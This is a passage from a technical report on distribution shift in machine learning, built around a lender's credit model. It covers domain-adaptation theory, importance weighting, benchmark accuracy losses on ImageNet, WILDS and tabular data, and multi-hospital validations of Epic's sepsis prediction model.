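Goldblum and colleagues think no-free-lunch theorems mostly don't matter in practice, because the assumption that all rules are equally likely describes a world of pure noise. A random string of bits has at most a 1 in 500,000 chance of compressing by 20 bits or more, yet the labels in real datasets compress by far more than that. Real problems also seem to share much of their structure. When they rearranged tables of data on ad clicks and flight delays into images, networks designed for computer vision still predicted well, and a bound based on description length accounted for most of the networks' accuracy. *Overfitting has a limitation* (2025) describes evenly spread inputs as unrealistic, but it proves a no-free-lunch theorem for uneven ones too, using Rényi entropy,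 a measure of how spread out the inputs are.

Ebtekar and colleagues agree that the world has structure, but ask what justifies a learner in expecting it. Past success doesn't, because each past problem can count as one case in a larger learning problem, and the same counting argument then applies to that. In their toy model of evolution, a population of creatures contains every possible rule in equal numbers, and those that give a wrong answer die each day. After three days all the survivors have a perfect record, but on the fourth day they do no better than chance. Appealing to simplicity doesn't justify the expectation either, since what counts as simple depends on the language of description. They propose favouring rules that a short program can produce from the information already at hand. Another predictor can beat this method only to the extent that its code already contains information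 about the answers. The ideal method can't be computed, though they see some evidence that leading AI systems roughly approximate it.

This dispute matters less to the lender than it may seem, because a learning algorithm poorly suited to loans will do badly on the test set, and the lender won't deploy the model. Goldblum and colleagues give a good reason to expect a general-purpose algorithm to pass that test. But they treat test cases from a different distribution as a separate question. Even if past loans follow a simple pattern, pensioners or foreigners may not follow the same one.

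### When only the mix of cases changes

Covariate shift, in which the inputs change in frequency but P(Y|X) stays fixed, is the easiest failure to handle mathematically. As before, P(x) is the share of applicants of kind x in the old population and e(x) is the model's error rate on them, which this kind of shift leaves unchanged. If Q(x) is their share in the new population, multiplying and dividing by P(x) gives

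$$R_{\text{new}}=\sum_x Q(x)\,e(x)=\sum_x P(x)\,\frac{Q(x)}{P(x)}\,e(x)$$

The right-hand side is an average over the old population, with each case weighted by w(x) = Q(x)/P(x). The lender can therefore estimate its error on the new population from old loans with known outcomes and enough new application forms to work out the weights. It doesn't need to know whether any of the new applicants repaid. Statisticians call this importance weighting.

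Suppose another of the lender's models is wrong for 5% of existing customers and 25% of new ones. If 90% of applicants are existing customers, the overall error rate is 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 25 = 7%. After an advertising campaign, half of the applicants are new, which raises the error rate to 15%. To get the 15% figure from 1,000 old cases in the 90/10 mix, the lender gives each of the 900 existing customers a weight of 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56, and each of the 100 new customers a weight of 0.5/0.1, or 5.

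The estimate now depends heavily on those 100 people. The usual formula for the effective sample size of weighted cases is

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}=\frac{1{,}000^2}{900\times0.56^2+100\times5^2}\approx360$$

so the margin at 95% confidence widens from 4.3 points to 7.2. If only 10 of the 1,000 old cases had been new customers, each of them would need a weight of 50, the effective sample size would be about 40, and the margin would be 22 points. With no new customers at all among the old cases, the weight would require a division by zero. This is the point at which a lack of overlap stops the method altogether.

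The identity also assumes that the lender knows the weights. With only two groups, the lender can find them by counting. But when old and new forms rarely match exactly, it has to estimate the weights with a separate model, and the margins above don't include that model's error.

### A bound for two populations

A more general result allows the relation between inputs and answers to change as well. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, consider a family H of yes-or-no rules and prove that every rule h in it satisfies

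$$R_{\text{new}}(h)\le R_{\text{old}}(h)+\tfrac12\,d+\lambda$$

The first term on the right is the error on the old population, which a test set measures. The second term depends on how different the inputs look to rules of this kind. Take any two rules in H and find how often they disagree about old applicants and how often about new ones. The largest possible gap between these two frequencies is half of d. The third term, λ, is the error of the best compromise, meaning the rule h* in H with the smallest sum of errors on the two populations:

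$$\lambda=\min_{h'\in H}\big[R_{\text{old}}(h')+R_{\text{new}}(h')\big]$$

The proof compares h with h*. If h is wrong about a new applicant, either h* is wrong too or the two rules disagree, so R_new(h) is at most R_new(h*) plus the rate of disagreement on new applicants. By the definition of d, that rate is at most d/2 above the rate of disagreement on old applicants. The two rules can disagree about an old applicant only if one of them is wrong, so the old rate is at most R_old(h) + R_old(h*). Combining these inequalities gives the bound.

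The lender can estimate d without knowing who repaid. It mixes old and new application forms and trains a second classifier to tell which are which. If the classifier's average accuracy on the two groups is a, then d/2 is about 2a − 1. An accuracy of 50% means that the forms look the same and d is zero. Suppose the accuracy is 60%, so that d/2 is 20 points, and that the best compromise rule is wrong about 8% of old applicants and 9% of new ones. Then

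$$R_{\text{new}}\le 12\%+20\%+17\%=49\%$$

This is hardly reassuring, because if a tenth of the new applicants default, a lender that refused nobody would be wrong about only 10%. The bound is loose even when the two populations are identical. If the best rule had an 8% error rate on each, d would be zero but λ would be 16%, and the bound would be 28% for a model whose true error was 12%.

Estimating d from a limited number of forms makes things worse. With m forms from each population, the theorem adds the allowance

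$$4\sqrt{\frac{2v\ln(2m)+\ln(2/\delta)}{m}}$$

where v is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the family of rules is. It is 13 for linear rules on a dozen inputs. With 10,000 forms from each population, the allowance alone is 65 points. It takes about a million from each to bring it down to 8. So the bound is useful mainly as an account of what can go wrong, and a lender shouldn't expect a usable error rate from it.

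The most serious difficulty is λ, because it includes a rule's error on the new population, which can be measured only with new cases whose answers are known. Suppose a lender enters one of two new regions, both with application forms that look exactly like the old ones. In the first region, people repay as they did before, and λ is 16%. In the second, everyone who would have repaid before now defaults, and everyone who would have defaulted now repays. A rule that is right about an old applicant is then wrong about the matching new one, so every rule's error rates on the old and new populations add up to 100%, and λ is 100%. The lender has the same old loans and the same new forms in both cases, so it would calculate the same first two terms.

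Ben-David and colleagues assume that λ is small in the cases that matter. Their example is a spam filter trained on some people's email and used by someone else. The new user gets different messages but probably agrees with the others about what counts as spam. That judgment is reasonable, and it comes from knowing how people use email. Trying to make d small can make λ larger. Some methods transform the inputs until old and new cases look alike, and Zhao points out that this may erase the information a good rule needs.

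### What unlabelled cases cannot settle

*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) shows that, in general, even a cleverer method cannot avoid these terms by making better use of the new forms. The paper considers three assumptions: that P(Y|X) is unchanged, that the inputs look similar (a small d), and that some rule in the family does well on both populations (a small λ). Without labelled cases from the new population, the first assumption and only one of the others, whichever it is, do not guarantee success.

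One of their examples, which uses points on a line, works just as well with incomes. Suppose the old applicants all have odd incomes in dollars and all repaid, while the new applicants all have even incomes and will all default. The lender uses rules that predict default below some income level. Any income band contains nearly the same share of the old applicants as of the new, so d is close to zero. No income occurs in both groups, so P(Y|X) can be the same for both. Yet the best rule for the old applicants, that nobody defaults, is wrong about nearly all the new ones.

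The example has no overlap, but Ben-David and colleagues note that giving a tiny share of the old applicants even incomes would restore it without changing the result. If that share is small enough, the lender is unlikely to find a single such applicant among its 40,000 past loans.

A small λ is not enough either. Suppose every past applicant was under 60 and repaid, and every new applicant is over 60. The new applicants might all repay, or they might all default. In either case, some simple rule is right about both groups, so λ is zero. But the lender cannot tell from its data which case it faces.

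The proofs for both examples compare two worlds that produce the same old loans and the same new forms but have opposite right answers for the new applicants. A method sees the same data in both worlds, so it must return the same rule. Whenever that rule is right in one world, it is wrong in the other, so its two error rates on these applicants add up to 100%, and at least one of them is at least 50%. Zhao gives this argument for the case in which some new applicants are of a kind that never appears in the old data.

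With overlap, the argument depends on how many different cases are possible. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) presents a theorem by Shai Ben-David and Ruth Urner for a setting that looks very favourable. The two populations have similar inputs, every kind of case is at least half as common in the old population as in the new one, and a single labelled case from the new population would be enough to find a good rule. Even so, no method can guarantee an error below ε with probability 1 − δ if the old and new samples together contain fewer than

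$$\sqrt{\big(1-2(\varepsilon+\delta)\big)\,|X|}$$

cases, where |X| is the number of possible inputs. A form with 12 fields and ten possible entries in each has a trillion possible versions. With ε and δ both at 5%, the lender would need about 890,000 forms. In smaller samples, too few new applicants match an old one for the old answers to be of use. Ben-David and Urner, in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, also found settings in which nearly all of these cases can be unlabelled ones from the new population, so cheap data can sometimes do much of the work.

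Importance weighting has the same limits. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues describe pairs of tasks that look identical in the data, yet weighting the old cases greatly improves the result on one and ruins it on the other.

These theorems cover the worst case, and real borrowers do not default according to whether their income is odd or even. According to the same paper, adaptation plainly works in practice. The theorems show that when it works, it depends on some fact about the two populations that the lender has to know from elsewhere. A modest number of new loans with known outcomes could supply that fact. In the income example, the first few defaults would reveal the problem.

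### Newer bounds

Recent work has tried to replace λ with something that a user can measure. Chen and Xia (2025), in *General and Estimable Learning Bound Unifying Covariate and Concept Shifts*, start from the problem that a change in P(Y|X) is undefined without overlap. Instead of comparing old and new answers for identical inputs, they compare them for similar ones. A method called optimal transport finds the cheapest way to move the old cases onto the new ones, and in doing so it pairs each old case with new cases close to it. The average distance within pairs measures the change in inputs, S_X, and the average difference between the answers measures concept shift, S_{Y|X}. The version in Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, is

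$$R_{\text{new}}\le R_{\text{old}}+a\,S_X+b\,S_{Y\mid X}$$

where a and b depend on how sharply the model's output and the loss can change. The bound also covers numerical predictions and questions with more than two answers.

They tested the bound on a public competition to predict the temperature at which enzymes lose their structure, training a model on 60 families of enzymes and applying it to 120 others. The estimated bound was usually slightly above the actual error. Most of the bound came from concept shift, which helps explain why thousands of competitors had struggled with the task. The bound also followed the error closely for handwritten digits whose colours changed between training and test. For pictures of objects in different artistic styles, it was much looser but still rose and fell with the error.

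The measure of concept shift has two drawbacks for a lender. The first is that it needs new cases with known answers. A lender with 1,000 of those can already use Hoeffding's inequality to estimate its new error rate to within 4.3 points, so the new bound adds only a breakdown of the loss into two sources. The second is that the estimate is too high when outcomes are partly a matter of chance. Suppose everyone in two identical groups has a 10% risk of default. The true concept shift is zero, but in a random pair, one person defaults and the other doesn't 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 18% of the time, and the method counts this as a difference. Chen and Xia prove a limit on this excess, which is small if the inputs nearly determine the answer, but for loans they don't.

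Poudel's paper is about a different unknown, which is when conditions will change. The economy is either calm or in crisis, and the model has a fixed error rate in each state. If crises made up a share π of the training period and make up a share π′ of the period of use, then

$$R_{\text{new}}-R_{\text{old}}=(\pi'-\pi)\,(R_{\text{crisis}}-R_{\text{calm}})$$

Suppose the lender's model is wrong 10% of the time in calm periods and 30% of the time in a crisis. If crises make up 10% of the training period, its error rate over that period is 12%. If they make up 40% of the next two years, the error rate rises to 18%. The 6-point rise is the increase in the crisis share (0.3) times the gap between the two error rates (20 points). Poudel also proves that a learner trained only on calm periods has some extra error that no amount of calm data can remove. The proof again uses two worlds that are identical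 until the crisis comes.

Poudel tested the idea on 25 years of daily prices for ten stock indices, including the S&P 500 and the Nikkei 225. In each of 84 windows, the study trained five kinds of model on eight years of data to predict whether an index would rise or fall the next day, then tested them on the following two years. Poudel multiplied the change in the share of crisis days by a measure of how different calm and crisis days look, and compared the result with the change in error that the formula attributes to the mix of days. The correlation was 0.729 using the actual share of crisis days in the test years, but 0.084, indistinguishable from zero, using a forecast of that share from the training years alone.

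The first figure is less impressive than it looks, because the change in the share of crisis days is a factor in both of the quantities compared, which guarantees some correlation. The second figure is weak evidence that crises are impossible to forecast, because the forecast was poor. It used the chance that a calm day is followed by a crisis day to estimate the share of crisis days over two years. With the switching probabilities used earlier, that chance is 1%, but crises would take up 20% of days in the long run. A better forecast might be somewhat more accurate, although eight years of prices contain few crises to learn from, and a lender's records may contain one recession or none.

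## How much accuracy is lost on real data, and which condition has failed?

Researchers who have applied trained models to new data with known answers report accuracy losses from about one percentage point to more than thirty. With photographs, much of the loss comes from pictures that are harder than the training pictures or unlike them. With records about people, the largest losses come mainly from a change in P(Y|X), which means the same record goes with a different answer in the new place.

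### The rebuilt ImageNet test

ImageNet is a large collection of photographs sorted into classes such as "goldfish" and "throne". By 2019, researchers had spent almost ten years tuning models against the same test images, and many suspected that this had inflated the scores. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) tested this with a second set of 10,000 images, built in the same way as the first. The researchers took photographs with similar upload dates from the same website, Flickr, and gave paid online workers the same instructions for checking them. The best model's accuracy fell from 82.9% on the old images to 72.2% on the new ones. The accuracy of AlexNet, a much older network, fell from 56.5% to 44.0%.

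Chance could explain only about one point of this. Tuning to the old test should have hurt the newest models most, since they came after the most rounds of tuning, but the better models lost slightly less and the ranking hardly changed. The remaining explanation was a difference in the images. Each worker had looked at a grid of 48 pictures and selected the ones that showed, say, a throne. Recht and colleagues called the share of workers who selected a picture its selection frequency, and they built three correctly labelled test sets that used it differently. Compared with the original test, average accuracy was 2.1 points higher on the pictures that workers selected most often, 3.2 points lower on pictures above a 70% cut-off, and 11.8 points lower on pictures chosen to match the original set's selection frequencies.

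The matched set should have been as easy as the original. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, found out why it wasn't. Only about ten workers had judged each picture, so luck affected every selection frequency. Suppose someone flips a pile of fair coins ten times each and keeps those that land heads every time. On paper these match a pile of two-headed coins, but half of their future flips will be tails. Unfiltered Flickr pictures were on average less clear than ImageNet's, so a Flickr picture with a high score was more likely to have been lucky. In a simple model of the process, if n workers judge each picture, the share of the new set that truly resembles the old one is

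$$\frac{n}{n+\alpha+\beta}$$

where α and β describe how clarity varies among the Flickr pictures. If both are 2, ten workers give 71%, and the other 29% of the set is no clearer than unfiltered Flickr. When Engstrom and colleagues had 40 workers judge each picture, the average selection frequency was 85.2% for the old set and 80.7% for the new one. After they corrected for this, only about 3.6 of the 11.7 points remained unexplained.

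So most of the loss came from a failure of statistical regularity. Unclear pictures had become more common, even though people had tried hard to keep the mix the same. What counted as a throne, for example, had not changed.

Later models do better on both sets. *Xray-Visual Models* (2026), a paper on image models trained on social-media data, lists scores of 89.5% on the original images and 83.2% on the rebuilt set for ViT-22B, 89.3% and 81.6% for Perception Encoder, and 88.4% and 81.4% for DINOv3. The gap has shrunk from about 11 points to between 6 and 8, but the ratio of mistakes on the two sets has barely changed. The best model in the 2019 study made 1.6 times as many mistakes on the rebuilt set as on the original images, and these three make 1.6 to 1.7 times as many.

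### Ten shifts from practice

A rebuilt test set is a mild change. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) collects ten datasets with larger changes of the kind that users of models meet in practice. Seven of them show the range. The scores are percentages from standard models of the time.

| Task | Comparison | Familiar | New or worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find tumours in tissue images | Known hospitals, new hospital | 93.2 | 70.3 |
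| Name the animal in a photo | Known cameras, new cameras | 47.0 | 31.0 |
| Find heads of wheat | With and without training images from the new fields | 63.3 | 49.6 |
| Classify land use from satellite images | With and without training images from later years, worst region | 48.6 | 32.3 |
| Complete computer code | Known projects, new projects | 75.4 | 67.9 |
| Detect toxic comments | Average, worst demographic group | 92.2 | 56.0 |
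| Judge the sentiment of reviews | Average, reviewer at the 10th percentile | 71.9 | 53.8 |

The animal scores are an average over species that gives rare ones the same weight as common ones; the rest are accuracies.

The largest drop is for toxic comments, where the place and time stay the same. The model already did badly on comments that mention certain groups, but these were a small part of the data, so its average accuracy was still 92.2%. If it classified only those comments, accuracy would fall to 56%, as in an extreme version of the lender's freelancer campaign. The tumour detector loses accuracy because hospitals stain and scan tissue differently, so the new hospital's images look unlike any in the training data and overlap is poor.

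In the wheat comparison, the training images came from Europe and the test images from other places, including North America. Wheat grows more densely in some regions, which makes the heads harder for any model to find. Comparing accuracy on European and North American fields would therefore mix this extra difficulty with the effect of unfamiliarity, a problem that many measurements of lost accuracy ignore. Koh and colleagues avoided it by training a second model on a mixture that included images from the new fields, then testing both models on the same new images. The difference of 13.7 points is therefore due to what the first model had not seen.

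The same check would help the lender. Suppose its model's error rate is 12% at home and 18% in a new region. If a model trained on loans from the new region would be wrong 17% of the time, only one point of the six-point increase comes from using a model trained elsewhere. The other five arise because the new region's borrowers are harder to predict.

### Records about people

Lenders, hospitals and public agencies mostly work with tables in which each row is a person and each column a recorded fact. Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2023), in *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift*, assembled 15 yes-or-no prediction tasks that use such tables. For each task, they tuned models built from many decision trees, a standard choice for tables, and compared the best model's accuracy on groups seen in training with its accuracy on new groups.

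The median loss was 5.1 points. A model that predicted whether a worker earned at least $56,000 lost 1.25 points in a new region of the United States. One that predicted diabetes lost 4.5 points on people of a different race, and one that predicted whether diabetic patients would return to hospital within 30 days lost 5.9 points on those admitted by a different route. The task closest to the lender's was predicting repayment of home-equity credit, where the model lost 22.6 points on borrowers whom an outside estimate had placed at a different level of risk. The largest loss was 34.5 points, for a model that predicted whether a pupil would answer the next question correctly and was tested at new schools.

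These losses are differences in accuracy between two groups of people, so they include any difference in how hard the groups are to predict. Some of the 22.6-point loss might remain even if the model were trained on the new borrowers.

Liu, Wang and colleagues, in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, asked which part of the joint distribution was responsible. Their 2023 study used five datasets from the US Census and traffic records, with 22 methods and more than 86,000 configurations of them. To divide up each loss they used Cai and colleagues' method, which compares the old and new relations on the kinds of case that both places share. They illustrated the results with seven shifts:

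| Prediction | Change of setting | Points lost | Share due to P(Y\|X) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% |
| Residential mobility | Mississippi to Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% |
| Taxi trips | New York to Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% |
| Public health insurance | Nebraska to Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% |
| Road accidents | California to Oregon | 21.6 | 60% |
| Public health insurance | 2010 to 2017 | 6.4 | 13% |
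| Income | Mostly young to mostly older Californians | 11.2 | 0% |

The last shift is artificial. The researchers could hardly find a clear case of covariate shift, so they created one by changing the proportions of people over and under 25.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023) also looked at 169 moves in which accuracy fell by more than eight points. In 87% of them, by the paper's detailed count, more than half of the loss came from changes in P(Y|X), though the introduction gives 80%. *Rethinking Distribution Shifts*, a version of the study revised in August 2025, covers eight datasets, 172 pairs of settings, 45 methods and 90,000 configurations. Changes in P(Y|X) are still the most common kind of shift in that version.

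### Why photographs and records differ

People label photographs by looking at them. Someone in Hawaii and someone in Mississippi will almost always agree that a picture shows a goldfish, and everything they need to decide is in the picture. P(Y|X) can therefore stay nearly fixed while the pictures change a lot. Liu and colleagues make an exception for data with many labelling errors.

A row in a table leaves out much of what determines the outcome. An American census record gives a person's education and occupation, but not the local job market or cost of living. When Liu and colleagues applied their California income model to Puerto Rico, they found the largest changes in P(Y|X) among college graduates in fields such as management, business and education, meaning that the same degree and job went with a different chance of earning over $50,000. In the insurance task, the missing information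 may be the rules about who qualifies, which differ by state.

This looks like a failure of contextual regularity, but an unrecorded variable may be behind it, as education was in Cai and colleagues' West Virginia model. Liu and colleagues suspect missing variables, though they can't tell from their data how much of the change those variables explain. The distinction matters in practice because a lender that can identify the missing variable can start collecting it. If borrowers with the same full circumstances do repay differently, the lender needs new loans with known outcomes.

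In TableShift, Gardner and colleagues found that accuracy losses rose with the change in P(Y), the overall share of each answer (a correlation of about 0.7), and had no clear relation to their measure of change in P(Y|X). This seems at first to contradict the account above, but it may be partly because the two changes often occur together. If a smaller share of graduates in Puerto Rico earn over $50,000, P(Y|X) falls for graduates and P(Y) falls for the island, so the same difference would appear as a change in P(Y|X) in one study and a change in P(Y) in the other.

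Arithmetic explains another part. The lender's improved model misses 20% of defaulters and wrongly flags 10% of repayers. If the default rate rises from 10% to 40% and those two rates stay the same, the model's overall error rate rises from 11% to 14%, because more of the applicants are defaulters, whom it misclassifies more often. The studies also used different shifts. Most of TableShift's are between kinds of people, such as patients with different insurance, whereas most of Liu and colleagues' are between places. When Liu and colleagues trained models on the largest demographic group in several popular datasets and tested them on the smallest, the models did nearly as well as ones trained on the smallest group. For records, then, a move between places seems more likely to change P(Y|X) than a move between groups in one place, although this evidence comes from only a handful of datasets.

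### Do better models stay better?

Even if every model loses accuracy in the new setting, the lender could still pick the best one if the ranking stays the same. The ImageNet rebuild suggested that it would. Miller, Taori and colleagues tested this with more than 3,000 models in *Accuracy on the Line* (2021). They plotted each model's accuracy in the new setting against its accuracy in the old one, on a scale that stretches out values near 0% and 100%, and measured how closely the points followed a straight line. R², the share of the variation that the line accounts for, was 0.996 for ImageNet and its rebuilt version, and 0.98 for satellite images from later years. For animal photographs from new cameras, it was 0.88 among models first trained on ImageNet, but 0.54 among the others.

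In the image tests, simple methods from before deep learning fell on the same line as neural networks. More training, or more data of the same kind, moved a model along the line but not above it. *Validity Challenges in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Miller, 2022) reports a similar pattern for text. Models that answer questions about Wikipedia passages showed no sign of overfitting to a popular test, but they all lost accuracy on passages from other sources, and their ranking stayed mostly the same.

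The bounds in the previous section don't predict this, because they would allow the points to scatter widely. Recht and colleagues offer a simple model in which a line does appear. Give each classifier a single level of skill, s, and let the difficulty of the pictures follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. If the chance of a right answer depends only on skill minus difficulty, accuracy is

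$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{s-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+1}}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal curve. Undoing Φ, which is what the stretched scale does, leaves a linear function of s for each test set, so one accuracy is a linear function of the other. With σ = 1, suppose that the mean difficulty rises from 0 to 0.5. A model that was right 84% of the time drops to 74%, and one that was right 50% of the time drops to 36%. Both get worse, and the better one stays ahead.

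Recht and colleagues don't present this as the true explanation, but it suggests when the ranking of models might change on new data. The ranking holds if models differ only in one general skill, but it can change if models with the same score rely on different clues, which is called underspecification. This seems to be what happens with the tumour images. Miller and colleagues found that models with 95% accuracy at known hospitals ranged from about 50%, which is no better than guessing, to 95% at the new one.

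Tabular data show the same weakness. In Liu and colleagues' study, R² was 0.84 for the artificial change of age and 0.75 for the change from 2010 to 2017, where changes in the inputs caused most of the loss. For the five moves between places, it ranged from 0.04 to 0.51. A lender that used its best domestic model abroad might therefore have done little better than if it had picked a model at random.

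TableShift reports a correlation of 0.81 between old and new accuracy across 15 pooled tasks. A task that is easy for one group tends to be easy for the other, and this alone produces a correlation. The result therefore doesn't show whether the best of several models for one task will stay the best, which is what the lender wants to know.

A model that is more accurate on data like its training data can be less accurate on data from elsewhere. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) found in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that wrong labels and irrelevant inputs are together enough to cause this. Suppose some of the lender's files record a default that never happened. A flexible model can fit these files only by using details unrelated to repayment, such as the branch code. Relying on these details may do little harm in the region where the model was trained, but in a new region they take other values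 and the model makes new mistakes.

Overall accuracy can also hide a group for which the ranking of two models is reversed. Suppose 80% of the lender's new applicants are salaried and 20% are seasonal workers. Model A is right about 85% of the salaried applicants and 70% of the seasonal workers, and model B about 92% and 55%. B is more accurate overall, by 84.6% to 82%, but much less accurate for seasonal workers. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched for such groups in widely used benchmarks. According to MIT LIDS's *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, Salaudeen trained thousands of models in one setting, then looked for cases in a second setting that the most accurate ones got wrong. The team set aside cases that were simply hard to classify,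 and found groups of similar cases for which the overall relationship between accuracy in the two settings did not hold.

A search through thousands of cases for a reversed pattern will find some by chance. The groups make sense to a human reader, which is some protection against this, but testing the pattern on models not used in the search would be stronger. Even so, the finding weakens the case for choosing a model by its average performance alone. The lender should at least compare its candidate models on the groups it expects to grow.

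### How researchers chose the shifts

The lender can't learn from these studies how often models fail after deployment, because the researchers selected for failure. Koh and colleagues wanted datasets with large drops and left out several realistic shifts where accuracy held up. These included recognising objects on roads in different places, judging reviews from different years, and predicting whether people stopped by the police had weapons, across races and locations. Gardner and colleagues kept only tasks with a statistically significant gap. Liu and colleagues' figure of 87% covers only moves where accuracy fell by more than eight points, so it doesn't describe moves in general. A typical change of setting is probably less harmful than the ones in these studies, but we can't work out how much less from the benchmarks.

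The choice of shifts is narrow in other ways. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) notes that the makers of NICO++, an image benchmark, measured the shifts in earlier datasets and found that they covered only a small part of the possible range. Good results on public tests also may not carry over to a company's own work. In *Xray-Visual Models*, the smaller version of Perception Encoder had an AUROC of 0.89 at matching advertisements with similar advertisements, but only 0.56 at matching Instagram videos with advertisements, where guessing would score 0.5. The company's own model, which had the advantage of training on social-media posts, reached 0.67 on the videos.

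For the lender, the most important gap in this evidence is change over time. It will usually apply its model to next year's customers in the same places, while most of the tests on tabular data compare different places or groups. *Understanding the Limits of Deep Tabular Methods with Temporal Shift* (2025) contrasts TableShift with TabReD, a benchmark whose makers argue that all tabular data belongs to a particular time, so models should be trained on earlier records and tested on later ones. Only one of the seven shifts above was a natural change over time. It was the mildest, and most of its loss came from changes in the inputs, which is encouraging but is the result of a single task over seven years.

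The census tasks also use much the same questions and the same definition of the outcome on both sides of each comparison. They can show what happens when people with the same recorded income and education live under different conditions, but not what happens when the records themselves change, such as when a form switches from gross to net income or "default" is redefined as being 30 days behind on payments.

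## Why does one model perform differently from hospital to hospital?

Hospitals that use the same prediction software treat different patients, order different tests and may disagree on who has the disease. Several research groups have tested one such product, the Epic Sepsis Model, and their results differ widely.

Sepsis is an extreme reaction to infection that damages the organs. It contributes to about a third of hospital deaths in the United States. Early treatment saves lives, but the first signs are vague. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells software for medical records, released a model that reads each patient's record every 15 to 20 minutes and scores the risk of sepsis from 0 to 100. If the score reaches a threshold the hospital has chosen, staff get an alert.

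### The first version

Epic built its sepsis model on more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, which had supplied none of that data. The model raised alerts on 6,971 patients (18%), but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 cases of sepsis (67%). Only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. In 660 of the 843 cases it caught, doctors gave antibiotics in time, so alerts could add little in those cases.

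The Michigan team measured an AUROC of 0.63 for Epic's sepsis model, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, attributed the gap to how Epic had labelled sepsis. According to University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic had counted patients as having sepsis if hospitals billed for it, and billing practices vary between hospitals. Epic had also set the start of sepsis at the moment a clinician intervened. Singh did not think Epic's analysis was wrong, only that it used a different definition. In this report's terms, contextual regularity had failed, because the Michigan team was asking a different question. In Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*, the company responded that sepsis has no single accepted definition and that Sepsis-3 didn't exist when Epic developed its first model.

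A second possible cause is the use of antibiotics as an input. Doctors often order antibiotics because they already suspect sepsis, so an order predicts the diagnosis well but gives them no new information. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, checked how much this mattered in 77,582 hospital stays, also at Michigan. When they counted every score up to discharge, including those given after sepsis had set in, the AUROC was 0.87. It fell to 0.62 when they counted only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, when they also excluded scores from after the first sign that doctors were testing for sepsis or treating it.

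Part of that last drop occurs because less is on record early in a stay, which makes prediction harder for any model. Kamran and colleagues therefore built a simple comparison model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits but no doctors' orders. Its AUROC fell from 0.60 to 0.51, a loss of 0.09, compared with 0.15 for Epic's model, so perhaps 0.06 of the Epic model's loss came from relying on doctors' orders. A model that relies on orders will also depend on local habits, since an order for antibiotics means less in a hospital that prescribes them freely.

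Hospitals also differ in the patients they treat. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a comparison of nine hospitals with more than 800,000 encounters. The model did worse where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several illnesses at once, possibly because sepsis is harder to distinguish from a very sick patient's other conditions.

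The alerts may have been useful despite the model's poor accuracy. ContagionLive's *Prospective Real-World Study Finds Epic Sepsis Model Speeds Antibiotics* reports a study in which patients got antibiotics sooner and spent fewer days in hospital when their doctors received the alerts. Kamran and colleagues cite another study that found no reduction in the time to antibiotics.

### The second version at four health systems

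Epic released a new version of its sepsis model in 2022. It combines many decision trees, uses the Sepsis-3 definition, and can be tuned on a hospital's own past patients. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 organisations still had the old one. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) covers 227,091 encounters at four health systems, each of which had tuned the model before switching it on. To compare the health systems, the researchers found the threshold at each one that caught 60% of sepsis cases.

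| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory (Atlanta) | MetroHealth (Cleveland) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis incidence | 5.9% | 7.1% | 3.7% | 2.2% |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold for 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| Positive predictive value | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Cases starting in the emergency department | 39% | 44% | 72% | 60% |

The new version performed better than the old one at every site. The old version's AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 across the sites. The new version also depends less on what doctors have already ordered. Its AUROC was still between 0.80 and 0.90 when the researchers counted only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture.

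Differences in how common sepsis is cannot alone explain the results in the table. If the hospitals differed only in this way (label shift), a fixed model would have the same AUROC and specificity at each, and its positive predictive value would be higher where sepsis is more common. But sepsis is more than twice as common at Michigan as at MetroHealth, and the model's positive predictive value is lower at Michigan because its false alarm rate is 17% there, compared with 4% at MetroHealth.

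Wong and colleagues suspect that the model recognises infections patients bring from home better than those that develop in hospital. Michigan and Oregon are specialist centres with many complicated patients and long stays, whereas the other two systems include community or safety-net hospitals.

Performance also depends on how quickly a hospital runs blood counts. Epic advises hospitals to ignore scores from the first hour unless a blood count is available, so the researchers excluded patients who met the sepsis criteria in that hour and had no blood count. This removed 10% of sepsis cases at Emory but 30% at Michigan. If those patients count as missed, the 60% sensitivity falls to 54% at Emory and 42% at Michigan. A hospital could raise this figure by running blood counts faster, without changing the model.

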